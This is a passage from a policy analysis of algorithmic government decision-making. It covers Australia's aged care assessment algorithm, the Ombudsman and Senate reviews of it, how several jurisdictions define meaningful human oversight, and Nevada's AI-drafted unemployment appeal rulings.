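Support at Home soon drew complaints. On 9 February 2026, Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", according to Egan (2026), *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. She was alluding to Robodebt, but Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that the comparison is inexact because an assessor still meets each person. By April, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the assessment tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

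About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by the time of the Hindustan Times commentary, and an advocacy network for older people reported a 50 per cent rise in requests for information and support. Assessors had been completing more than 200,000 assessments a year, so probably fewer than 1 per cent of applicants asked for a review. This does not show that the other results were right, because an applicant has 28 days to ask, often does not know how the program decided her level, and may be too ill to challenge a government department.

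The individual cases are still worrying. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait set by the algorithm. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told journalists she felt "fury" that it was being used as a prescriptive algorithm.

The program could classify people only as fast as assessors could visit and interview them, which limited how quickly a fault could spread. At the earlier rate, that was still about 4,000 people a week. Staff and families objected from the start, so the slow pace gave the department time to notice problems. But the people who noticed them in individual cases had no power to act, and each week's assessments went through the same calculation.

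The government responded by making it easier to correct the record, but staff are still not allowed to change the result. Delegates who found an error already had 42 days to ask for a correction. In June 2026 the government changed how errors can be corrected, and the department also added a function for editing an assessment after the assessor has completed it. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thought the function was inefficient and a way to avoid deeper questions about the tool.

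An assessor who forgot to record a fall can fix the mistake by editing her answers. But if every answer is right and the level is still too low, editing helps only if she falsifies an answer. Allowing edits but not overrides may therefore encourage assessors to falsify answers when an override would be a more honest way to help the same person.

In July 2026 the government announced that assessors could also refer results they consider wrong to the department. This could work reasonably well as a compromise. A small central team would reach more consistent decisions than thousands of assessors, and it would see which kinds of case recurred. If assessors referred 5 per cent of 200,000 cases a year and each took two hours, the department would need only about a dozen full-time reviewers. However, the reviewers would not have met the applicant, and they could not choose another level if section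 81-10 bound them as it binds the delegate.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal departments, opened an inquiry into the automated assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight and accessible review. Anderson's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

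Anderson agreed with the department that the current law gives assessors no authority to replace the program's results, but he criticized how the department had arrived at that law. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...". His finding fits the order of events, since the department first told assessors they could adjust results and then discovered, or decided, that its own Rules prevented them from doing so.

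Anderson also questioned the evidence for the algorithm. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to refine the classification. He replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This matters especially for the requirement to accept the result, because the result was only advisory in the trials and participants had no occasion to object to its being binding.

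Anderson also found that the department had complied with neither of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions, one on transparency and review and the other on auditing. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts would be able to use it to reproduce a person's result. That is a sensible test, because experts need to be able to repeat a calculation to find errors in it.

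The department also supervised the assessors poorly. It had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts or checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, a summary of a newspaper report. This weakens the case for letting every assessor override the result, since some may lack the training to do it well, and equally the case for a binding result, since the algorithm depends entirely on what those same assessors enter.

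Anderson thought many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate, Orange City Life reports, but he relied on complaints and other evidence about how the system was administered, not on a representative sample. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* recounts one family's complaint that the program had given their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a case can show that at least one person needs an override, but not how often the program fails applicants.

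The department could find out fairly cheaply whether assessors are right when they disagree with the program. Qualified assessors could record the level and priority they would choose before seeing the program's result, with no effect on funding. A panel of clinicians could then examine a random sample of cases, including those in which the assessor and the program agreed, and follow some applicants to see how they managed. If the assessors were usually right when they disagreed, the ban on overriding the program would be hard to defend. If they mostly raised levels without good reason, the government would have evidence for its position, which it now lacks.

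Anderson's ten recommendations, made without such a study, included changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. This is defensible even without an error rate, because a fixed set of questions will occasionally miss something important. The error rate matters more for deciding how freely delegates should be able to override results. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for referring complex cases, EconoTimes reports. Anderson had doubted that this process was enough.

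### The Senate's interim report and the position now

The Senate had begun its own inquiry soon after the scheme started. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) lists a broad remit, including fees, prices and the effect on hospitals, and a reporting date of 24 November 2026. The committee instead issued an interim report with 19 recommendations and extended the inquiry to November 2027.

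The Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News report. This would make better use of what the assessor saw, because the person who met the applicant would have the power to override. Anderson would give that power to the delegate, who generally has to rely on the file but can compare cases from several assessors, which would do more to preserve consistency.

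Senators argued that the algorithms frequently underestimate people's needs. The Greens chair, Penny Allman-Payne, alleged that the scheme was rationing care, and the opposition's Anne Ruston had long objected to making an algorithm's result final. Government senators declined to comment on the interim recommendations, so the report does not show whether the governing party will support an override.

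On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages, and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help. The government argues that money is scarce, yet a member of parliament told the House that it had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Rae blamed the underspend on providers' limited capacity, while the providers' association claimed that providers could have served 30,000 more people. If the providers are right, the budget could have covered many corrections to people's funding levels, but if Rae is right, higher levels would not immediately produce more care.

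In October the government promised a review route for people in exceptional circumstances, and it expects to open the route in January 2027. Its effect will depend on who can start a review, what counts as exceptional and whether the reviewer can choose a different level. An applicant whose result is one level too low may lose A$10,000 a year, yet might not qualify for a review if their circumstances are otherwise ordinary.

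The government has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. Campaigners want the government to act sooner. Their petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has already passed a bill to restore human control and that the government is blocking it in the House. For now, an assessor who disagrees with a funding level may refer the case to the department but must still accept the level.

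## How current laws divide decisions between software and officials

Australia's rules on the status of its aged care results were written for a single scheme. Other governments have written general rules for any program an authority might use, and those rules divide decisions between software and officials in quite different ways. A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter.

A woman applies for a disability benefit because back pain keeps her from working. A program trained on earlier claims scores her medical records and work history and recommends refusing the claim. An official, who may lawfully reject the recommendation, opens the file and approves the refusal two minutes later. He has not read the letter on page 30 in which her doctor explains why she cannot sit for more than half an hour.

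### German law and the absence of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017, lets authorities issue an administrative decision entirely by automatic equipment on two conditions. A legal provision must permit it, and the decision must involve neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*, according to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. *Ermessen* is discretion over the result, such as whether to waive a repayment. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether the facts fit a vague legal term, as when examiners grade a candidate.

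Section 35a doesn't authorise any particular automated decision, so another law has to. For broadcasting fees, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcaster issue notices automatically, again only where it has no discretion or latitude. Nearly every household pays the same fee, so the broadcaster has little to judge.

A disability benefit would probably fall under a looser rule. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that German tax law and social law each have a provision allowing fully automated decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The authority chooses whether to automate. Legislators regarded these two fields as especially suitable for automation, which is easy to accept for routine pension adjustments. But a claim that depends on how much pain someone is in seems to be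 the kind of case that needs an official.

But neither provision helps the woman in the example much, because both concern decisions made entirely by machine. On a common reading, "entirely" means that nobody worked on any step of the procedure, and an official did work on her claim, if only for two minutes. German procedural law is therefore fairly strict about when an authority may leave officials out, but offers much less protection when an official takes part without paying attention. She would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and the *SCHUFA* judgment, and argue that the score was decisive.

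A provision in a bill from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, comes closer to her problem. An authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions must consider facts that the person supplies, such as those in the doctor's letter, if they matter to the case and the automatic procedure would not pick them up. The duty concerns what evidence the authority considers, so an authority could breach it whether or not an official had approved the result.

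### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22, its rule on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces that article with four new ones. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling.

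The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). This is accurate for many decisions, which an organisation may now automate if it informs people, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request.

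The description fits a disability claim poorly because health data belong to a special category. The Act still forbids solely automated decisions based on such data unless the claimant has explicitly consented or the organisation meets a stricter test. For a benefits office, the test is generally that a law requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest justifies using the data. The claimant's position therefore depends heavily on whether the two minutes an official spent on the claim count as meaningful involvement.

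The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for an official's review. The official should review the decision while he can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The official in the example may meet the first four, but he fails the last because he never reached the letter.

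In the ICO's view, an official has to apply the criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and care with some files does not make up for a lack of it with others. English common law, by contrast, lets an authority sample decisions that it makes in bulk. An authority could therefore meet its common-law duty by sampling and still be making solely automated decisions under data protection law.

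Most employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, describes a case in which a manager looked properly at candidates the program had marked green, but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. A benefits official who refuses a claim after spending two minutes on a long medical file is reviewing it in much the same way, although the ICO sets no minimum time.

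The case study also shows that, under the same procedure, humans can decide the claims that succeed while software decides the ones that fail. An average review time would hide this. If an office spends thirty minutes on each of 500 approvals and two minutes on each of 500 refusals, the average is sixteen minutes, which is far from the time spent on any claim.

People who only enter data do not count as meaningfully involved, nor do those who design the system. By that standard, if Britain copied Australia's aged care assessment, the decision might be solely automated even though an assessor interviews the applicant at home. The assessors could reply that they do more than enter data because they choose which clinical tests to use, but they still have no control over the result.

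If a law authorises a solely automated refusal, the woman can ask for a human to intervene afterwards. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this "intervention" from "involvement", which happens during the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, makes a similar distinction between human review that determines whether a decision is solely automated and review that an organisation carries out to comply with the law. Involvement protects the claimant before she loses the money, but she has to know about intervention and be well enough to ask for it.

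Ministers can change the British test by specifying in regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. For instance, they could declare a quick check sufficient for a category of benefit claims. The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

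Section 80 also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, the official's power to reject the recommendation would be enough to keep the decision from counting as entirely automated, even if he read nothing. Parliament used both tests in the same section, so it evidently understood the difference between having an opportunity to judge and actually judging.

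### Material influence in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system before any official uses it. Systems are high-risk by default in certain areas, including access to essential services (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Under Article 6(3), the provider can avoid this classification if the system is intended for one of four limited tasks and poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

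Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* lists these jobs. In a benefits office, a program might perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by date. It might improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a decision letter. It might compare an official's decisions with earlier patterns and point out deviations, so long as it does not replace or influence the official's completed assessment without proper human review. Or it might prepare a file for someone else to assess.

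A program that recommends a refusal does more than any of these. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Scoring a claimant's health and capacity for work is profiling. The program in the example is therefore almost certainly high-risk.

A provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human oversight does not change. Human involvement can still help a provider show that a system only does preparatory work for a decision.

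Intended purpose is an awkward test of influence because the provider declares it before anyone knows how officials will use the software. If a company sells software that summarises medical files, and overworked officials stop opening the files, the summary becomes the main evidence even though nobody intended this. According to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, the Commission considers how decisions are made in practice to be relevant, including whether decision-makers systematically rely on the software. That is sensible, but a regulator can only observe such reliance after the software has been used on real claimants.

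The Act also has a gap for very simple programs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the Act covers an automated decision-making system only if it is an AI system, which must infer how to generate its outputs. Robodebt did harm, but it divided a yearly income by 26, and it is doubtful that this counts as inference. Under a similar limit in the ICO's draft, software that merely applies a simple rule set by a human may not be making a decision of its own. The draft gives the harmless example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. It also lists penalties and tax liabilities among the decisions with legal effects, so a British Robodebt might well be covered, but its operators could argue that it was not.

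Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard their output and being aware of automation bias. This duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like this one and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). Systems already in use on the starting date generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems face a stricter rule. Until the high-risk rules apply, a European claimant must rely mainly on data protection law and her own country's administrative law.

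### Impact in Canada and the principal basis in the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist federal officials as well as systems that replace them, so it applies without anyone having to settle whether a decision was really automated. Its duties increase with the impact of the decision. For decisions with high or very high impact, the 2021 version requires specific points for human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human" (quoted in Green 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Canada has since revised the directive, so the current wording may differ.

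Refusing someone the income she lives on would probably count as high impact. The directive would then apply from the start, and the agency could not avoid it by adding an official. But the quoted words may require only the official's approval. He made the final decision in the sense that nothing happened until he clicked, and the sentence does not specify how well he had to make that decision.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, makes extra precautions depend on whether an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. Because the phrase is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", an output can be one of several, and a claimant would not have to show that the score outweighed everything else. The German word *maßgeblich* in *SCHUFA* suggests that stricter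 test. If the official looked at little besides the recommendation, it is hard to identify another basis for the decision.

Both documents are instructions to government agencies rather than statutes. A central department can insist that an agency follow them, but a refused claimant will generally find them harder to enforce in court than a British claimant would find the 2025 Act.

Now suppose that the official takes thirty minutes, reads the doctor's letter and still refuses the claim.

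| Rule | Approval in two minutes | Refusal after thirty minutes with the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| German provisions on full automation | Do not apply, since an official took part | Do not apply |
| EU AI Act | High-risk system | High-risk system |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably solely automated, so allowed only on strict conditions | Not solely automated |
| Canada's directive | Applies; a human made the decision at least formally | Applies; a human made the decision in substance |
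| US memorandum | Score probably a principal basis | Less clear, if the file persuaded the official |

Only the British classification clearly depends on what the official did. This gives an office a reason to let the official read the file, because the restrictions on automated decisions then don't apply, but also a reason to produce records that look like careful reading. The European and Canadian rules give an office no such reason to add an official, but they also don't change a decision's classification if the official starts to review it properly. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring authorities to test and monitor any influential system regardless of who signs, and by imposing further limits if officials only rubber-stamp its recommendations.

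### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. He concluded that all three approaches rest on the mistaken assumption that people can reliably supervise the software.

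Green thinks rules against solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because adding a token official may be enough. Most high-stakes systems also already involved an official, so the rules did not apply to them. The British reform addresses part of this criticism, but Green's objection to meaningful involvement is more fundamental.

Ben Green finds that policies generally treat human oversight as meaningful only if officials can override the output, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the computer. Many officials can already override recommendations, but American judges often do so badly. Explanations are meant to help people understand the system, but in several experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In London, police officers using live facial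 recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

These findings reflect a problem that engineers know from other kinds of automation. An agency buys a program because it expects the program to predict better than its staff, and then tells the same staff to catch the program's mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. The disability official would have to form his own view of the claim, work out why the program's result differed, and decide which was more likely to be wrong, but two minutes is hardly enough time for the first step.

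Green then argues that oversight rules cause harm by making bad tools acceptable. If an agency would not trust a score to decide by itself, he thinks it should improve the score or stop using it. His example is the Wisconsin court's decision in *Loomis*, which allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so the line between informing a decision and determining it is unclear, and an agency can exploit that. Austria's employment service praised its program's precision when promoting it, but called the program a second opinion when people complained.

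The argument is strongest for systems whose purpose is objectionable. If a government should not be using facial recognition to watch a neighbourhood, an attentive reviewer only makes the surveillance more efficient. Similarly, the Dutch benefits reviewers could have corrected every wrong score and still ruined parents for small mistakes.

It is weaker as a general claim about what people can do. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which ordinary people made predictions from the same facts as the program, while an official in a real office may have information that the program lacks. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many erroneous scores, and the later Colorado trial suggests that a score can help officials who barely follow it. Giving a tool what it lacks also does not always repair it. The doctor's letter describes how one woman sits and stands, and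 a program built from past claims may never handle such evidence well, though it may still help find a missed test result in 200 pages of records.

So the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that nobody should assume an oversight arrangement works. Green's practical recommendations are fairly close to this. He doesn't want officials removed, and he accepts that algorithms may inform decisions requiring discretion if rigorous research shows a benefit.

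His recommendations depend on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. German law has an equivalent of the first criterion but not the second. Robodebt shows why both are necessary. Its designers treated the debts as simple arithmetic that required no discretion, but their method of calculating them was wrong.

### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger, which she called a "moral crumple zone". The human nearest to a failure takes the blame, despite usually having had little control over the technology or the organisation that chose it. This protects both the technology and the organisation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

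Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers for misusing it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief and the vendors had decided that officers should work with the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

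The disability official could easily end up in the same position. If a newspaper reports that the office refused a woman who could not sit, the office can produce a log showing that he approved the refusal after two minutes. The log will not show that his manager expected 200 decisions a day, which takes six hours and forty minutes at two minutes each. Good record-keeping, which the ICO rightly recommends, can therefore protect claimants while exposing officials to blame. This risk is particularly high under Italy's rule that individual officials remain solely responsible, unless courts also consider their working conditions.

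It would also be a mistake to blame the institution for everything. Green concedes that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly. An official who has an hour to review a file and ignores the letter at the top has done something wrong, and knowing that he might have to explain himself may make him read the next one. It seems fair to hold him responsible for what he had the time, information and authority to do, and his superiors for the rest. Data protection law already takes roughly this approach. The British safeguards, for example, are duties of the organisation that controls the data, not of the individual employee.

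### Testing the reviewers before launch

Green would address the weaknesses of oversight by requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, and to show that it improves decisions when people use it, before they adopt it for a high-stakes decision. He suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public to find obvious problems, then running experiments with the officials who will do the work.

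For the disability program, the agency could collect old claims for which a panel of doctors has established the right answer, then attach wrong recommendations to some and correct ones to the rest. Officials would decide the claims under normal conditions, and the agency would count how many wrong recommendations and how many correct ones they rejected.

The results of such a test need careful interpretation, because the test will usually contain more errors than real casework. Suppose every file comes with a recommendation to refuse, and an official rejects 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 4 per cent of the correct ones.

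| Per 1,000 recommended refusals | In the test | In daily work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations he rejects | 75 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations he rejects | 30 | 38 |
| Wrong decisions after his review | 205 | 73 |

With the same skill, the official reduces the number of errors in the test but increases it at work. At these rates, he reduces errors only if more than about 12 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. He may also become less watchful when errors are rare, and then catch fewer than 30 per cent of them.

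The reviewer prevents 15 wrongful refusals but approves payments to 38 people who were not entitled to them. Keeping him is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment, which may well be true for someone who cannot work. Legislators could make that judgment openly and set the reviewer's task accordingly. They would need these figures to do so sensibly, but none of the five tests for classifying a system or decision depends on how well its reviewers perform.

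An agency can also use a pretest to compare ways of organising the work. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm if they recorded a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Caseworkers in Allegheny County already work in this order. In the disability office, this order would force the official to open the file, and the agency would learn how often the recommendation changed his mind.

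### Audits of human review

Test results can become outdated. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits over several years, and Green cites such changes as a reason to keep monitoring. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the British regulator advised organisations that year to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Such decisions may count as solely automated. Reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

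Green worries that such guidance pushes officials to disagree for the sake of it, when most overrides may do harm. The ICO's wording partly avoids this because frequent agreement is a problem only if the reviewer can't show a real assessment. An official who agrees with an accurate program in 98 per cent of cases meets that standard if his notes mention evidence such as a doctor's letter and explain why it did not change the outcome. However, a manager who receives a monthly list of override rates may judge officials by those rates without reading the notes.

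Review times are useful because an official cannot easily dispute a very short one. If reading a page takes a minute, an official who spent two minutes on a 40-page file cannot have read it all. A long time proves much less, since he may have left the file open during lunch. An auditor should therefore look at the share of refusals that took less than the minimum plausible time, not at the average time. Logging which documents the official opened would also help, although staff may reasonably dislike such close surveillance, and an official can click through every page without reading it.

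Neither measure shows whether the decisions were right. To find out, the agency needs a second official to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the score or the first decision. If the second official disagrees with 10 out of 100 refusals, and a medical panel sides with the claimant in all 10, the true error rate is probably between about 5 and 18 per cent. The same rate in a sample of 1,000 would narrow the range to between about 8 and 12 per cent. The audit will still miss mistakes that both officials make because they have to follow the same instructions, as in the Dutch case.

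Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities. Results may be uneven in Britain too, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Putting the duty on the institution

Green proposes that an agency, in addition to producing its own evidence, must publish its justification and obtain approval from the public or an elected body before using an algorithm. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the city council's permission for surveillance technology, after a public meeting on its uses and effects. For national agencies, he suggests a process like the American one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft and invites comments.

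Publication might have exposed Robodebt's averaging before the launch, but approval by elected politicians is a less certain safeguard. The Dutch parliament left a hardship clause out of its childcare benefits law, and a popular campaign against benefit fraud could also lead politicians to approve a harsh algorithm. Without independent technical advice, a council would have to take the agency's word for the results. The procedure would take months, which is acceptable for a program that refuses disability benefits but too long for one that sorts mail.

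The agency has to remain responsible after the launch. If an audit found that 10 per cent of refusals were wrong, disciplining the official would not help the other people he had refused, most of whom would not know they had a reason to appeal. The agency knows who they are, so it could suspend the recommendations and reopen the refusals itself, as Michigan eventually did with its fraud findings, and pay for the extra staff from the program's expected savings.

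## What human decision costs in speed and accuracy, and how much harm it prevents

An agency that reopens wrongful refusals pays for extra staff once, but an agency that has an official decide every case pays for them every week, and people wait longer for an answer. Whether the added expense and delay are worthwhile depends on how much harm the officials prevent, which an agency can roughly estimate before launching a program.

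### Wrong decisions before the halt

The number of wrong decisions an agency issues before it stops a faulty program is roughly

*decisions per week* × *error rate* × *share of errors not caught* × *weeks until the halt*.

Suppose a program gets 30 per cent of cases wrong and the agency takes 26 weeks to stop it. If the program decides alone, it completes 20,000 cases a week and nobody catches its errors, so it makes 20,000 × 0.3 × 26 = 156,000 wrong decisions. If officials decide each case with the program's advice, they complete 400 a week and catch half the errors, so they make 400 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 26 = 1,560 wrong decisions.

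The officials' slower pace accounts for a factor of 50 in this hundredfold difference, and their checking accounts for the remaining factor of 2. They would issue 3,120 wrong decisions if they kept their pace but caught no errors, and 78,000 if they matched the program's pace and caught half the errors.

The figures are invented, but a factor of 50 is realistic, since Robodebt at its peak sent letters 52 times as fast as officers had once opened files. Catching half the errors may be optimistic. The formula also leaves out the errors officials make by rejecting correct outputs. If they rejected 5 per cent of correct outputs, they would add 364 errors.

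The two factors are not independent either. If the officials stopped reading the files, they might decide 4,000 cases a week and catch no errors. They would then issue 31,200 wrong decisions in 26 weeks, 20 times as many as before, although the output would still be legally advisory.

A program that makes 6,000 wrong decisions a week should attract complaints sooner than officials who make 60, so the agency might stop it earlier. But the agency would have to stop it within two days to keep the total below 1,560 wrong decisions. The Australian government took almost three years to stop Robodebt after newspapers began reporting false debts.

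Deciding cases slowly also only postpones errors unless someone uses the time to find the fault. At 400 cases a week, the officials would need 25 years to decide the 520,000 cases that the program decides in 26 weeks. If nobody ever found the fault, the officials would get 78,000 of those cases wrong, half as many as the program.

### The people still waiting

| After 26 weeks | Program alone | Officials with advice |
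|---|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions | 364,000 | 8,840 |
| Wrong decisions | 156,000 | 1,560 |
| Cases left undecided | 0 | 509,600 |

If these are debt demands, most of the 509,600 people lose nothing by waiting, while the agency collects some money late. Half a year's delay on a €2,000 debt at 4 per cent interest costs the agency €40, whereas a wrong demand can cost an innocent person the full €2,000. During a delay, people also lose payslips and old debts become harder to collect, but an agency can usually tolerate these problems.

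Now suppose the cases are benefit claims, every applicant is entitled to the money, and every error is a wrongful refusal. After six months, the program has paid 364,000 people and refused 156,000, almost a third of the total. The officials have paid 8,840 people and left 511,160 unpaid, more than three times as many as the program.

Waiting harms a claimant less than a refusal, because the claimant can still expect to be paid with arrears, but it can do lasting damage. During the pandemic, unemployed people who waited longer for appeals were more likely to fall behind on home and car payments, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. A real agency would probably hire more staff before half a million claims piled up, or tell its officials to read faster, and faster reading would weaken the checks.

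### Reversing errors in bulk

Errors made by a program can be easier to correct than errors made by people. Once an agency finds a faulty rule, it can search its records for every case the rule affected and recalculate them all overnight. Officials' mistakes follow no pattern that the agency could search for, so it would have to reopen all 10,400 files to find them. At 20 minutes per file, that would take two people about a year.

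This advantage depends on the records containing the right answer. Australia could identify every debt based on averaged income, but it could not tell which of those debts were really owed without people's payslips, so it refunded them all. Errors in a statistical score are harder to find because the score can be wrong about a particular person without any faulty rule to search for.

If the agency reversed 90 per cent of the program's 156,000 errors, 15,600 people would still be left with wrong decisions, ten times the number of people whom officials wronged in the first place. Correction also comes late, so some of the people whose decisions were reversed would already have lost a home or a job.

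### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Nevada hopes to keep an official in every unemployment benefit appeal without the usual delay. The official, called a referee, holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for a system that drafts the ruling based on the hearing transcript, the documents and the law. The draft is advisory. The referee signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

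State officials have given estimates of the time this saves that are hard to reconcile. They first told The Nevada Independent that the system would cut an average of three hours' work to five minutes, a reduction of 97 per cent. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency's IT chief, Carl Stanfield, said the draft took two minutes and the referee's check three to five, but the state estimated that the process was only four times faster. That matches the reduction of "up to 75%" in the agency's award entry, Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025). A 75 per cent reduction from three hours would leave 45 minutes.

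*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026) gives the most cautious figures. A spokesperson said that review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the program's five, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without the program. This would save a lot of time on a three-hour case but none on a ten-minute case, which may take longer.

These claims probably rest on tests. The officials spoke in 2025 as if referees were already using the system, but according to the March 2026 report, the agency would start "in the coming weeks", after accuracy problems had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both faults. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the system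 as rolled out but gives no results from live cases, so the system's current status is unclear.

The agency had already reduced the backlog without the software. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that it had fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000. *Wrong answers, faster* puts it at more than 10,000 that summer, which would still be a reduction of about three-quarters. The system costs US$2.6 million in total. If a referee costs US$60 an hour, that would pay for more than 14,000 three-hour rulings.

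### How carefully referees would have to check

The contract required state workers to judge the program's ruling correct in 90 per cent of cases, though Sewell wanted a somewhat higher rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, while referees working alone would get 40 wrong. With the program, referees would have to catch 60 of the 100 wrong drafts to match the accuracy they would have alone. The agency's claims about speed don't include the referees' own error rate, which is needed to judge whether 90 per cent is good enough.

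Stanfield's best argument is that the referee attended the hearing and so can recognise a mistake in the draft. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, referees have heard something for themselves, though here the program has a transcript of it. But a hearing can last five hours, and the referee may not remember everything that was said. At ordinary speaking speed, the transcript would run to about 45,000 words, which a referee cannot read in 30 minutes, let alone five minutes.

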